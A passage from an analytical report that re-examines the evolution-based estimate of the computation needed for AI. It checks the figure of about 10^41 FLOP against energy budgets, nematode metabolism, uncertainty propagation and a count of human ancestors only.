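Ahuja and Schmidt present the high figures for the caloric and brain approaches, about 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40, as upper bounds. They suggest replacing Cotra's figure of 10^41 with the lower of the two, since both are below it.

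But these results seem to leave out nearly all of the billion years. Dividing the best guess for the brain approach by its efficiency shows how much energy went into it:

8.67 × 10^37 FLOP ÷ 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule ≈ 1.73 × 10^24 joules

That is less than half of the 4 × 10^24 joules that Erdil allowed for one year. The high figure in the Landauer row implies almost the same energy, if the temperature is 3 kelvin. The digits suggest that the energy figure came from the sunlight reaching the Earth. Sunlight arrives at about 1.73 × 10^17 watts, which gives 1.73 × 10^24 joules in 10^7 seconds, or about four months. Perhaps the calculation used 10^7 seconds as a rounded year and never multiplied by the number of years.

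The draft uses the brain's efficiency to convert the energy the Earth absorbed over the last billion years into FLOP. At 4 × 10^24 joules a year, that energy is 4 × 10^33 joules, which gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP. The caloric approach gives about 4 × 10^46 FLOP. Both are far above Cotra's total, so they give no reason to lower it.

### Whether a brain's efficiency can set a ceiling

Ahuja and Schmidt argue that a joule used by a human does more computing than the average joule of sunlight, most of which only warms the air, the ground and the sea. This is almost certainly right for computation by neurons. Other nervous systems may be more efficient than ours, but they would need an enormous advantage to make up for all the sunlight whose energy never reaches a neuron. The argument is less secure if we also count the chemistry inside every cell. The Santa Fe Institute describes the whole biosphere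 as orders of magnitude more efficient at computing than supercomputers.

The ceiling still depends on how much computation we attribute to the brain. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s corresponds to 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, so the ceiling could be 100 times higher or lower. The brain's efficiency is also not a physical limit. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* estimates that conventional chips could eventually do about 10^35 FLOP with 5 × 10^20 joules. That is 2 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, four times the central figure for the brain.

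We can get a much lower ceiling by counting only the energy that living things captured. They have processed an estimated 10^20 tonnes of carbon since life began, according to the study Crockford describes. Burning sugar releases about 39,000 joules per gram of carbon, so this carbon held roughly 4 × 10^30 joules. If all that energy had powered tissue as efficient as a human brain, the total would be 2 × 10^44 FLOP, about 2,000 times Cotra's figure.

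At 300 kelvin, the same energy could erase at most 1.4 × 10^51 bits. Shulman and Bostrom's most detailed neuron model gives a total of up to 4 × 10^51 FLOP, so nervous systems can't have erased even one bit per operation. That total can only describe the work of a computer simulating them in great detail.

### Following the food

We can make a realistic estimate by tracing energy from plants to neurons. The calculation below is original to this report, and two of its inputs are guesses.

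| Step | Input | Power left (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy fixed by plants, algae and microbes | 2 × 10^11 tonnes of carbon a year, from Crockford | 2.5 × 10^14 |
| Share that animals use | 5%, a guess | 1.2 × 10^13 |
| Share of that used by nervous tissue | 2%, a guess | 2.5 × 10^11 |

At the brain's 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, the result is

2.5 × 10^11 watts × 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP/s

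Cotra's figure is 10^25 FLOP per second. The new rate gives a total of 1.6 × 10^41 FLOP over 415 million years, the effective time from the earlier calculation with a rising population.

The inputs are too uncertain to expect such a close match. Data on soil nematodes give the first guess some support. The worms breathe out 0.11 billion tonnes of carbon a month, according to *The pervasive impact of global climate change on plant-nematode interaction continuum*. If they do so all year, they use 0.7% of the carbon that living things fix, though winter freezing may make their share a little lower. All animals together therefore probably use at least 1%. The only measured figure used here for nervous tissue's share of the body's energy is the human one, about 20%, and our brains are unusually large for our bodies.

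If animals use 1% of the energy and nervous tissue uses 0.5% of that, the rate falls to 6 × 10^23 FLOP/s. If both shares are 20%, it rises to 5 × 10^26 FLOP/s. Someone who already knows Cotra's answer can easily pick values in between that reproduce it.

The calculation also explains why Erdil's total is so much higher. Living things capture about 0.2% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which is within the 0.1 to 1% that Erdil allowed for evolution. Erdil in effect assumes that all of this energy is used for computation, about as efficiently as in a brain. In the food calculation, only a thousandth of it reaches nervous tissue, which accounts for most of the gap between 10^45 and 10^41.

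### The energy budget of one worm

Nematodes allow a more direct test, because we have both their number and their energy use. Their yearly respiration corresponds to about 1.6 × 10^12 watts. Dividing this by the 4.4 × 10^20 worms that van den Hoogen and colleagues estimated gives 3.7 × 10^-9 watts per worm.

The energy available helps narrow down the number of nematodes. At the same power per worm, 10^23 nematodes would use more energy than all plants, algae and microbes capture. Even 10^22, the top of Cotra's range, would use 15% of that energy, which is hard to believe for one group of animals. Cotra's central figure of 10^21 would use only 1.5%.

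The test is less informative about how much each worm computes. At the human brain's efficiency, 10,000 FLOP/s would take 2 × 10^-10 watts, about 5% of the power a worm uses, which seems a reasonable share for a nervous system. The middle estimate for a worm, 3 × 10^6 FLOP/s, would take 6 × 10^-8 watts, 16 times as much as the whole animal uses.

This argument against the middle estimate is weaker than it looks, because that estimate includes constant updates to every connection and the human figure doesn't. Constantly updating human synapses too would take 4 × 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which raises the brain's efficiency to between 2 × 10^15 and 2 × 10^16 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, the worm's 3 × 10^6 FLOP/s would take 4 to 40% of its power. The upper part of that range is still rather high, but energy no longer rules the estimate out.

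The food calculation has the same limitation, since it relies on the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain. Per synapse, Cotra's rate for a nematode is close to the human rate, so it isn't independent of that estimate either. If the right figure for the brain were 10^17, the food calculation and a nematode estimate scaled down from the brain would both be a hundred times higher, and they would agree just as well. Their agreement is therefore evidence that the number of animals and the relative rates for worms and people are roughly right, but not that a human brain does 10^15 FLOP/s.

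## How uncertain the total is

An error in any factor carries straight through to the total. If there are ten times as many nematodes as Cotra supposed, the total is ten times as large, unless some other factor is too high and partly cancels the error. How wide a range should we put around 10^41, then? The easiest way to answer is to add the exponents instead of multiplying the numbers:

log₁₀(total) = log₁₀(seconds) + log₁₀(animals) + log₁₀(FLOP/s per animal)

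With Cotra's figures this is 16 + 21 + 4 = 41.

### How errors combine in a product

We assume that our uncertainty about each exponent follows a bell curve. The standard deviation measures the curve's width. The true value has about a two-thirds chance of lying within one standard deviation of the centre, and a 90% chance of lying within 1.645. If the errors are independent, so that knowing the error in one factor wouldn't help us predict the others, some will often be too high while others are too low, and they will partly cancel. To get the standard deviation of the sum, we then square the three standard deviations, add the squares and take the square root. The result is less than the three standard deviations added together.

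The numbers in this example are illustrative. Take standard deviations of 0.15 orders of magnitude for time, 0.7 for the average population and 1.2 for the FLOP/s per animal. In ordinary numbers, the 90% ranges are a factor of 1.8 either way for time, 14 for population and 94 for the rate. The last of these is about what we get by treating Carlsmith's 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the human brain as a 90% range. Together they give

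√(0.15² + 0.7² + 1.2²) = √1.95 ≈ 1.4 orders of magnitude

The 90% range for the total therefore extends 2.3 orders of magnitude either side of the centre. If the centre is 10^41 FLOP, the range is about 5 × 10^38 to 2 × 10^43 FLOP.

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the largest uncertainty contributes much more to it than the others. The rate per animal accounts for 74% of the variance, population for 25% and time for about 1%. The table shows how much the range would shrink if biologists knew one factor exactly.

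| Factor known exactly | Standard deviation of the total | 90% range, orders of magnitude either side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 | 2.3 |
| Time | 1.39 | 2.3 |
| Population | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| FLOP/s per animal | 0.72 | 1.2 |

Even a perfect record of every animal that ever lived would barely reduce the uncertainty in the total. The last row is close to the uncertainty of about one order of magnitude that Georgia Ray gave for the number of neuron-years, which doesn't require a conversion to FLOP.

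The standard deviation of 1.2 for the rate may well be too small. Centred on Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s, it leaves only a 2% chance that a worm needs 3 × 10^6 FLOP/s or more, the figure for graded voltages updated 100 times a second. That is hard to justify when the case for the higher figure is at least as good. A standard deviation of 2 would widen the total's 90% range to 3.5 orders of magnitude either side, and the rate would account for 89% of the variance. But the wider range would still have the wrong centre if 3 × 10^6 FLOP/s is the best guess for a worm. In that case, the central estimate of the total would be 3 × 10^43 FLOP.

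### Median and mean

If the exponent follows a bell curve, the number itself has a log-normal distribution. This distribution is very lopsided on an ordinary scale, so its median and mean can be far apart. The true value is equally likely to be above or below the median. The mean is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. If a number is equally likely to be 1, 100 or 10,000, its median is 100 and its mean is 3,367, because 10,000 makes up nearly all of the sum.

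For a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ orders of magnitude,

mean = median × e^(2.65σ²)

Since σ is squared inside an exponent, the gap grows extremely fast:

| σ, in orders of magnitude | Mean ÷ median | Chance that the true value exceeds the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 28% |
| 1 | 14 | 12% |
| 1.4 | 180 | 5% |
| 2 | 40,000 | 1% |

The estimate of about 10^41 is a median, and Epoch AI describes it as one. Cotra multiplied central guesses, and when every factor is log-normal, the product of the medians is the median of the product. Cotra's figure of 10^21 nematodes is likewise the midpoint of its range, 10^20 to 10^22, on a log scale. The ordinary average of the two ends would be about 5 × 10^21.

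With a standard deviation of 1.4 orders of magnitude, a median of 10^41 FLOP implies a mean of about 1.8 × 10^43 FLOP. Both figures describe the same beliefs, but the median is the better answer to "roughly how much was it?", while someone paying a fixed price per operation would budget with the mean.

The mean depends on the upper end of the distribution, where there is the least evidence. Suppose we cut off everything above 2 × 10^44 FLOP, the ceiling based on the energy that living things have captured. This removes less than 1% of the probability and lowers the median by about 4%, but it lowers the mean by four-fifths, to about 3.5 × 10^42 FLOP. A published mean for the neural total would therefore depend more on the author's assumptions about extreme cases than on what is known about animals.

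### The example of the Drake equation

The best-known treatment of this problem concerns the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in our galaxy we could detect. It multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long a civilisation remains detectable. People usually fill in one best guess for each factor and often get a large number. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why, if there are so many detectable civilisations, nobody has found any.

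Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from using single values for uncertain factors. They start with a toy model in which the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Using the average, 0.1, for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it had none would be about 4 × 10^-44.

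They then drew each factor at random from its range, multiplied the nine values, and repeated this many times (a Monte Carlo simulation). The galaxy was empty in 21% of the runs. The average number of civilisations was still 100, but the median was only about 9, because a few very small factors are enough to make the product tiny. The first calculation could not account for this because it treated each factor as a single, certain value.

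For the Drake equation itself, Sandberg and colleagues chose ranges that reflect current scientific knowledge. The mean was 27 million civilisations and the median was 0.32, so an optimist could cite the mean and a pessimist the median from the same model. The probability of less than one civilisation per galaxy was 52%.

The uncertainty about the number of civilisations also comes mostly from one factor, how often life begins on a suitable planet. This is so poorly understood that Sandberg and colleagues gave it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. When they fixed every other factor at the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance of less than one civilisation fell only from 52% to 41%.

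The neural total is much less uncertain. Nobody doubts that animals existed in enormous numbers, and none of the total's factors is uncertain by anything like 50 orders of magnitude. Its distribution might not be log-normal, though. A product of many independent factors tends towards a log-normal distribution because its logarithm is a sum, and a sum of many independent terms tends towards a bell curve. Three factors are too few to rely on this, and even with seven, Sandberg and colleagues got a lopsided curve because one factor dominated. The illustrative total is log-normal only because we assumed that each of its factors is.

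Sandberg and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require choosing ranges. They collected dozens of published guesses for the factors in the Drake equation and recombined them at random, which gave a 30% chance of less than one civilisation. The method wouldn't work for neural computation yet, because there are only two published calculations of the total in FLOP and one count of neuron-years.

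### Errors that move together

The square-root rule applies only to independent errors. In the group-by-group estimates, most of the figures for FLOP/s come from one guess about how many operations a synapse performs. If that guess is three times too low, so are the figures for worms, ants, fish and people, and the total. An error in counting one group affects the total much less. If the rate per synapse is the same in every group, tripling the number of ants raises the total for all animals except people by only about 60%.

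Adding more kinds of animal therefore makes the total more complete but not much more certain. Errors in the counts may partly cancel across groups, since we have no particular reason to expect the counts of copepods and ants to be wrong in the same direction. But the estimates for all groups rely on the same guess about synapses, so an error in that guess won't cancel, however many groups we add.

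The same problem affects comparisons with other estimates. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that Carlsmith's figure for the human brain affects all six of Cotra's biological anchors, and that estimates of the brain's computation range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If several anchors give similar amounts of computation, this may be partly because they share this input. Carlsmith's Open Philanthropy report gives a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. A log-normal distribution centred on 10^15 could have a standard deviation of more than four orders of magnitude and still be consistent with that.

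Errors in different factors can also be correlated. Small animals are more numerous than large ones and have fewer neurons, so a survey that raises the population estimate by including smaller animals should also lower the estimated average rate per animal. Food supply has a similar effect, because it can support fewer animals if each one's nervous system uses more energy. Both relationships make errors in population and rate more likely to cancel. In the illustration, a correlation of −0.5 between these errors would narrow the 90% range from ±2.3 to ±1.7 orders of magnitude, while a correlation of +0.5 would widen it to ±2.7.

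A common shortcut is to multiply all the low ends for a minimum and all the high ends for a maximum. With the illustrative 90% ranges, this gives 4 × 10^37 to 2 × 10^44 FLOP, or 3.4 orders of magnitude on either side instead of 2.3. If the factors are independent, the chance that all three are at or below their low ends is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. The wider range has about a 98% chance of containing the true total, so calling it a 90% range exaggerates the uncertainty.

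The shortcut gives the right answer only when the errors are perfectly correlated, so that if one factor is at its low end, the others must be too. Assuming this can be a sensible precaution when one bias might affect every measurement, as with the deliberately wide range for soil arthropods. It makes little sense for time, population and rate, because an error in dating the first neurons is unrelated to an error in estimating how many operations a synapse needs.

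### The spread Cotra gave

Cotra's distribution around 10^41 describes the computation needed to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods, and the history of animal brains is only one part of it.

Cotra built the distribution in two steps. The first combined uncertainty about the length of evolutionary time, the average population and the computation in a nematode's nervous system. It also included uncertainty about how AI designs compare with brains, which has nothing to do with how much computing animals did. Cotra then multiplied the result by a second distribution, with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, because AI developers might need more or less computation than evolution used. The second distribution has a longer tail on the low side because Cotra thought there was a substantial chance that much less would be enough.

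If the second distribution were symmetrical, its 90% range alone would extend about eight orders of magnitude either side of 10^41. Combining its standard deviation of 5 with the illustrative 1.4 for the history gives

√(5² + 1.4²) ≈ 5.2 orders of magnitude

On these numbers, uncertainty about the history accounts for about 7% of the variance. The curve would be nearly as wide even if biologists knew the animal total exactly, so its width doesn't measure Cotra's uncertainty about how much computing animals have done.

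Cotra's choice of centre also combines the two questions. Cotra expected AI developers to improve on natural selection fairly easily, for instance by using smaller populations, which was a reason to centre the curve below 10^41. But the calculation might have left out relevant computation, such as that done by the precursors of neurons. Cotra left the centre at 10^41 as "an easy fudge" to make up for the possible omissions. This may be reasonable for a forecast, but the centre of the curve is therefore not a corrected estimate of the animal total.

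### Two other attempts to deal with uncertainty

The Median Group, a research group that has also modelled AI timelines, made a quick Monte Carlo model of the computation done by all animal brains. Its inputs included estimates of the total mass of living animals (rather than their number), the share of an animal's body that is brain, the mass of a human brain and the computation a human brain does.

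A rough version of this approach can produce totals like Cotra's. If a 1.4 kg human brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, Cotra's 10^25 FLOP/s would take about 14 million tonnes of brain. The ocean's 10 billion tonnes of fish would have that much if brains made up 0.14% of their mass. But this assumes that a gram of fish brain does as much computation per second as a gram of human brain, so it has the same weakness as the other methods that scale down from the human brain.

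The group spent only a couple of hours on the model, mainly to check the order of magnitude, and concluded that nobody could simulate evolution with foreseeable computers. One member later suggested that anyone who wanted a more accurate figure should rerun the model with their own numbers. Running a Monte Carlo model a million times gives a more precise picture of what its inputs imply, but doesn't make those inputs more accurate.

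In the best-known complaint about missing distributions, *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn (2022) argued that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because it used fixed values for "core variables like compute price halving time and algorithmic efficiency" instead of distributions that change over time. Partly for this reason, his personal forecast was more spread out than the one from his adjusted version of Cotra's model.

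The complaint is about how fast computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve, not about the 10^41 figure, which already had a distribution. An error in a growth rate matters more than an error in a starting point because it compounds. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's model implied that effective compute (the amount of computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but later data showed growth of 10.7-fold. Effective compute would take about 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude at the slower rate and 12 years at the faster one. A hundredfold error in the amount of computation required would change the date by less than four years at the slower rate.

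Scott Alexander agrees with Hobbhahn in that review and suggests that distributions would have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which tests how much each input affects the result. Such an analysis might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input. As it was, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as forecasters now expect.

Hobbhahn's criticism applies better to Shulman and Bostrom's range, which varies only the computation per neuron. But using distributions for the number of insects and their neurons would hardly have widened the range, and a wider range would still be biased because it assumes every insect has a fruit fly's brain.

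### Uncertainty about the answer, or about the question

Ahuja and Schmidt list criticisms of the evolution anchor in a table, with the figure each one would lead to. Next to the original 10^41 FLOP are 10^45 and 10^60. The first is an estimate of the computation nervous systems did, the second is a generous ceiling based on sunlight, and the third is the computation needed to simulate molecules. Because these are different quantities, the 19 orders of magnitude between the smallest and largest don't measure the uncertainty in any one of them. Averaging the exponents gives 10^48.7 FLOP, a total that nobody has argued for and that doesn't estimate any of the three quantities.

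The table also has a correction for the possibility that evolution on Earth was lucky. Ege Erdil estimated that allowing for this could raise the computation needed to rerun evolution successfully by up to six orders of magnitude. Erdil also argued that no correction is needed if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all evolved within the last ten million years. The correction affects only how much computation someone should expect to use before a rerun succeeds, so it doesn't change the estimate of how much computing animals on Earth have done.

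Uncertainty about the computation needed to simulate the environment also applies to rerunning evolution, not to the total that nervous systems have done. Sempere writes in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that the error from leaving the environment out "could range many, many orders of magnitude".

The rate per animal is harder to deal with because it combines both kinds of uncertainty. Part of the gap between 10^4 and 10^10 FLOP/s for a nematode exists because nobody knows how simple a program could be and still reproduce a worm's behaviour. We could find out with better recordings and simulations. The rest comes from a choice about how much detail to reproduce, which we would still have to make even if we knew everything about worms.

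A single distribution that covers several standards of detail depends on how much weight its author gives each one, so two people with the same beliefs about worm nervous systems could publish very different ranges. A clearer approach is to choose one standard, such as the fewest operations that would reproduce an animal's behaviour, and give a range for it. Someone interested in another standard can estimate a separate total. Each choice of which animals to include also needs its own range, because counting only human ancestors changes what the total measures.

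## Should only human ancestors count?

Cotra's evolution anchor covers all animal brains, but Cotra calls the 10^21 nematodes in the calculation "our ancestors". Nematodes are a separate branch of the animal family tree, so none of them is our ancestor. At any moment, our actual ancestors belonged to one species, or to a few interbreeding populations, and there must have been far fewer of them than nematodes.

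Other texts have the same ambiguity. An online AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, repeats the figure of 10^21 "ancestors" soon after explaining that the total includes other animals. Shulman and Bostrom describe their estimate as computations performed "in our evolutionary past", but it includes the neurons of insects, copepods, birds and other animals that aren't our ancestors. Ahuja and Schmidt choose the broader reading, explicitly assuming that developing human intelligence took the brain activity of every organism with neurons that has lived so far.

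The choice matters a great deal. A count of our own lineage comes to roughly 10^35 FLOP, about a millionth of Cotra's total.

### The argument from lost innovations

The case for counting only the lineage has four premises:

1. Evolution shaped the human brain through the genes we inherit.
2. Animals get their genes from their parents, so ours came to us only through ancestral populations.
3. Whatever other species evolved after they split from our lineage therefore never reached us, and most of it disappeared when those species died out.
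4. Computation counts towards producing human intelligence only if its results reached us.

One participant in the online discussion *Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines?* argues for the third premise with an example from the Permian period, which ended about 250 million years ago. Hundreds of thousands of animal species lived then, including many small burrowing species. Only one of those burrowers was the ancestor of all mammals, and everything the others had evolved is gone.

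Birds are a living example. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* concludes that the last common ancestor of mammals, birds and reptiles probably already had all the main divisions of the pallium (the upper part of the forebrain, which includes our cortex). Each lineage then changed these divisions separately, so we inherited the shared layout but none of the later changes in birds. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) reports that birds and mammals both have far more neurons than reptiles in the brain regions associated with higher cognition.

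The second premise has exceptions. Bacteria often pass genes between species, as the participant acknowledges, and viruses have inserted some of their genes into ours. But neither bacteria nor viruses have neurons, so these exceptions add no neural computation to the count.

The fourth premise is much weaker. Most of what our ancestors' brains computed left no trace in us either, because an animal's knowledge of where to find food or which neighbours to avoid usually dies with it. Even humans, who have culture, lose most of what they learn. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope supposes for the sake of argument that one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives in culture. If computation doesn't count when its results are lost, we would have to exclude nearly all of our own ancestors' computation too.

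Animals that lived in ancestral populations but died childless are another difficulty, because they passed on no genes. A defender of the lineage-only count can answer that natural selection consists of some animals leaving more offspring than others, so the childless animals are part of how the genes changed. This is a good answer, and it gives the count a natural boundary by including only animals that could exchange genes with our ancestors. But it abandons the fourth premise, so the defender needs some other reason to exclude whole species that left no descendants.

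### The argument from the cost of searching

Supporters of the whole-biosphere count can argue that animals without human descendants should count, just as 999 failed tries at a combination lock count toward the total when the thousandth opens it. Nobody looking at the Permian burrowers could have told which one would have human descendants, so anyone repeating the process without knowing the outcome would have to include them all.

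A defender of the lineage-only count might reply that parallel attempts are a poor substitute for one long one. A commenter on *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* makes this point about planets. Ege Erdil's reply includes a formula from Robin Hanson's model of how intelligent life arises, and the formula applies equally well to branches of the family tree. Suppose intelligence requires n unlikely steps in sequence. The chance that one lineage completes them all within time T is roughly proportional to T^n, as long as the chance is small. Doubling the number of lineages therefore doubles the chance that one succeeds, while doubling the time multiplies it by 2^n.

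Erdil gives Hanson's estimate of n as about ten, while Ahuja and Schmidt give it as about six. With six steps, one lineage that runs ten times as long has the same chance as a million lineages, because 10^6 is a million, but it needs only a hundred-thousandth of the computation. Real branches are less independent than this model assumes, since they share every step that their common ancestors completed. Still, the reply shows that the computation in failed branches could truly be part of the search nature carried out and also far exceed what an efficient search would need.

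Other species also affected our ancestors directly. When snakes catch the less watchful members of a primate population, they change which genes survive, and this selection depends partly on the snakes' nervous systems. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that even organisms that never become intelligent, such as microbes, can strongly influence those that do.

Defenders of the lineage-only count can treat these rivals, prey and parasites as part of the environment, which a computer might imitate with little computation. Cotra suggests, in a passage quoted in the comments on Nuño Sempere's *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, that if a simulation needs several intelligent agents, they could all be copies of one model. A commenter there thinks "the worms" don't matter much, and proposes simulating surroundings only for about 10 billion human-sized creatures, with about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s for each.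 Another commenter doubts that copies of one agent could reproduce the complexity of many species evolving together.

The proposed budget is 5 × 10^24 FLOP/s, half of what Cotra assigns to all nematodes. The brains in our lineage averaged less than 10^19 FLOP/s by the estimate below, so the surroundings would need hundreds of thousands of times as much computation as the ancestors. A lineage-only total therefore can't include all the computation needed to rerun our evolution unless the other species can be simulated with almost none.

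### An octopus our ancestors never met

A deep-sea octopus that lived 50 million years ago, when our ancestors were early primates living in trees, almost certainly had no effect on the course of human evolution. Its lineage had split from ours more than 500 million years earlier. It passed no genes to our ancestors, and it neither ate them nor competed with them.

The lineage-only count excludes the octopus, and so does the argument about rivals and parasites. Only the search argument can include it, and only if its branch might have produced human-level intelligence. In a set of slides, Carl Shulman concludes that the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants was relatively easy to evolve from their flatworm-like common ancestor. It is therefore at least plausible that the octopus branch could have produced human-level intelligence.

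A nematode on the same seabed is a much less plausible candidate. Six hundred million years ago, nobody could have predicted which small worm-like animals would have intelligent descendants. But by the time of the octopus, nematodes had existed for hundreds of millions of years without evolving large brains, so an observer would have had good reason to doubt they ever would. The search argument therefore weakens over time for the animals that make up nearly all of Cotra's total.

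A count of what nervous systems have done should still include octopuses and nematodes, whether or not they helped to produce us, because they have working nervous systems. But describing 10^41 FLOP as the amount of computation it took to find human intelligence requires the extra assumption that every branch was part of the search for as long as it lasted.

### The lineage in stages

A very simple lineage-only estimate treats all our ancestors as a population of small fish. With 10^10 animals at 10^9 FLOP/s each for 500 million years, the total is

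10^10 animals × 10^9 FLOP/s × 1.6 × 10^16 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^35 FLOP

A better estimate divides the lineage into stages, because brains grew while populations probably shrank. The table below is an original calculation that uses guesses for the populations. Today's 10^15 fish belong to roughly 35,000 species, an average of about 3 × 10^10 fish per species. The 10^11 wild mammals belong to about 6,500 species, an average of 15 million per species, but early mammals were small and probably had larger populations per species.

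The rates are based on 1.4 FLOP/s per synapse, which matches Cotra's figure for a nematode. This gives a modern fish about 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s, but the first fish probably had smaller brains, so the table uses 10^9. Georgia Ray estimates in a study for Eukaryote Writes Blog that a small lizard has about 11 million neurons, so early land vertebrates get the same rate as a modern fish. Early mammals get a little under half the rate of a mouse, and hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) get half the rate of a modern human.

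| Stage | Millions of years ago | Animals alive at one time | FLOP/s each | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small worm-like animals | 600–520 | 10^14 | 10^4 | 2.5 × 10^33 |
| Fish | 520–375 | 10^10 | 10^9 | 4.6 × 10^34 |
| Early land vertebrates | 375–200 | 10^9 | 4 × 10^9 | 2.2 × 10^34 |
| Early mammals | 200–65 | 10^8 | 10^11 | 4.3 × 10^34 |
| Primates | 65–7 | 10^6 | 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^34 |
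| Hominins before farming | 7–0.01 | 10^5 | 5 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^34 |
| Total | | | | 1.4 × 10^35 |

No stage of human ancestry dominates the total, because ancestors with larger brains had smaller populations. In the whole-biosphere count, by contrast, small animals contribute most of the computation in every period.

The table stops at the start of farming because the human brain had evolved by then. Including everyone who has lived since would add as much as 10^35 FLOP, nearly doubling the total from 600 million years of ancestors, because human populations have been so large over the last few thousand years.

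Fossils could improve the rates for the later stages. *Digitized endocasts and brains* (Jerison, Early and colleagues, 2025) provides measurements of 172 endocasts, casts of the space inside the skull, from living and extinct species spanning 60 million years. An endocast shows roughly how large a brain was, but brains of the same size can have very different numbers of neurons. Kverková and colleagues found that the relationship between brain size and neuron number may have changed substantially only four times in over 300 million years. If so, researchers could use one conversion from brain size to neurons for long stretches of the lineage. The rate for the first stage will remain a guess, because the ancestors in that stage were small worms without skulls.

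The population of these early worms is also the most likely source of a large error. If there were 10^17 of them instead of 10^14, they alone would contribute 2.5 × 10^36 FLOP, nearly 20 times the total in the table. But they couldn't plausibly bring the total up to Cotra's 10^41 FLOP. At 10^4 FLOP/s per worm, that would require an ancestral population of 4 × 10^21, four times Cotra's number for all the nematodes in the world.

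Counting only human ancestors gives a total near 10^35, which would have put the evolution anchor below Cotra's estimate for a brain-sized model trained on very long tasks (median about 10^38). Cotra decided against lowering the anchor by several orders of magnitude partly because it would then have fallen below that estimate. Cotra found that odd, because the evolution anchor is for people who expect AI training methods to be less efficient than Cotra's other anchors assume.

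### What genetics can say about ancient numbers

Most of the population sizes that geneticists publish for past animals and people are effective population sizes, which can be much smaller than the number of individuals alive at the time. Replacing the guesses in the table with them could therefore make the counts much too low.

In every finite population, some genes become more or less common by chance. This is called genetic drift, and it is faster in small populations. The effective population size, Ne, is the size of an idealised population that would drift, or become inbred, at the same rate as the real one, as *Reliable effective number of breeders/adult census size ratios in seasonal‐breeding species* explains. The census size, N, is the number of animals, although some biologists count only adults that could breed. Waples (2024), in *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*, recommends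 counting all adults alive at a given time because this makes species easier to compare. To estimate neural computation, we also need to count young animals, since their nervous systems are working too.

Ne is usually smaller than N because some parents have many more surviving offspring than others. According to Waples, this matters more than an unequal number of males and females. For a population of constant size, a standard approximation is

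Ne ≈ (4N − 2) ÷ (V + 2)

where V is the variance in the number of offspring per parent. If offspring are distributed at random, V is 2 and Ne is about equal to N. If a few parents produce most of the next generation and V is 38, then 1,000 adults have an effective size of only about 100.

This example matches a common rule of thumb. *Framework for assessing genetic variation in livestock* reports that an international biodiversity agreement adopted Ne = 0.1 × N as an approximation for many species. It also reports a lower median ratio, 0.03, in more than 500 livestock breeds. An effective size of 10,000 would mean 100,000 animals at the first ratio and about 330,000 at the second.

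Even these ratios are less certain than they look. *Effective/census population size ratio estimation* (Palstra and Fraser, 2012) reviewed 2,617 published estimates of effective size. Studies tried to relate only 508 of these to the number of adults, and did so correctly for only 160. *Genomic erosion in the assessment of species' extinction risk and recovery potential* adds that one population can have several quite different effective sizes, because estimation methods measure different effects of genetic drift and cover different lengths of time.

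Changes in population size cause another problem. Drift is so strong in small generations that the long-term effective size is close to the harmonic mean, which gives small values extra weight. Suppose a population has a million breeding animals for nine generations and 1,000 for one. The harmonic mean is

10 ÷ (9/1,000,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 9,900

but the ordinary average is about 900,000. The amount of computing depends on the ordinary average, so using the genetic figure would make the estimate about 90 times too low.

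Geneticists can sometimes recover census numbers for recent times. *Differences in local population history at the finest level* estimates Estonia's past population from the DNA of living Estonians. The results closely match historians' estimates except for the last three generations, though they only roughly reproduce the sharp rises and falls between 1500 and 1700.

Ancient DNA usually gives much less precise results. For three ancient African foragers, *Ancient DNA and deep population structure in sub-Saharan African foragers* reports effective sizes of 377, 2,640 and 5,470, and the confidence interval for the last has no upper limit. These figures describe the communities in which the foragers' recent ancestors found partners, not Africa's total population. They also depend on how densely people lived and how far they looked for partners.

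For most of our lineage, genetics can't give even a rough estimate of how many ancestors we had. Two copies of a gene in a population of constant effective size have a common ancestor about 2Ne generations back, on average. Geneticists often put the long-term effective size of our species at about 10,000. With 25 years per generation, that takes us back 500,000 years. Some parts of the genome go back several times further, and comparisons with other apes extend the record by several million years. Hardly any of the genetic variation among our fish ancestors has survived, so we can't use it to estimate how many of them there were.

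Genetic data therefore provide a real check only on the hominin stage. Dividing an effective population size of 10,000 by a ratio of 0.1 gives the 100,000 adults in the table. Using the lower ratio of 0.03 would roughly triple the estimate for that stage but raise the total for the lineage by less than a fifth.

### Mammals, vertebrates and everything else

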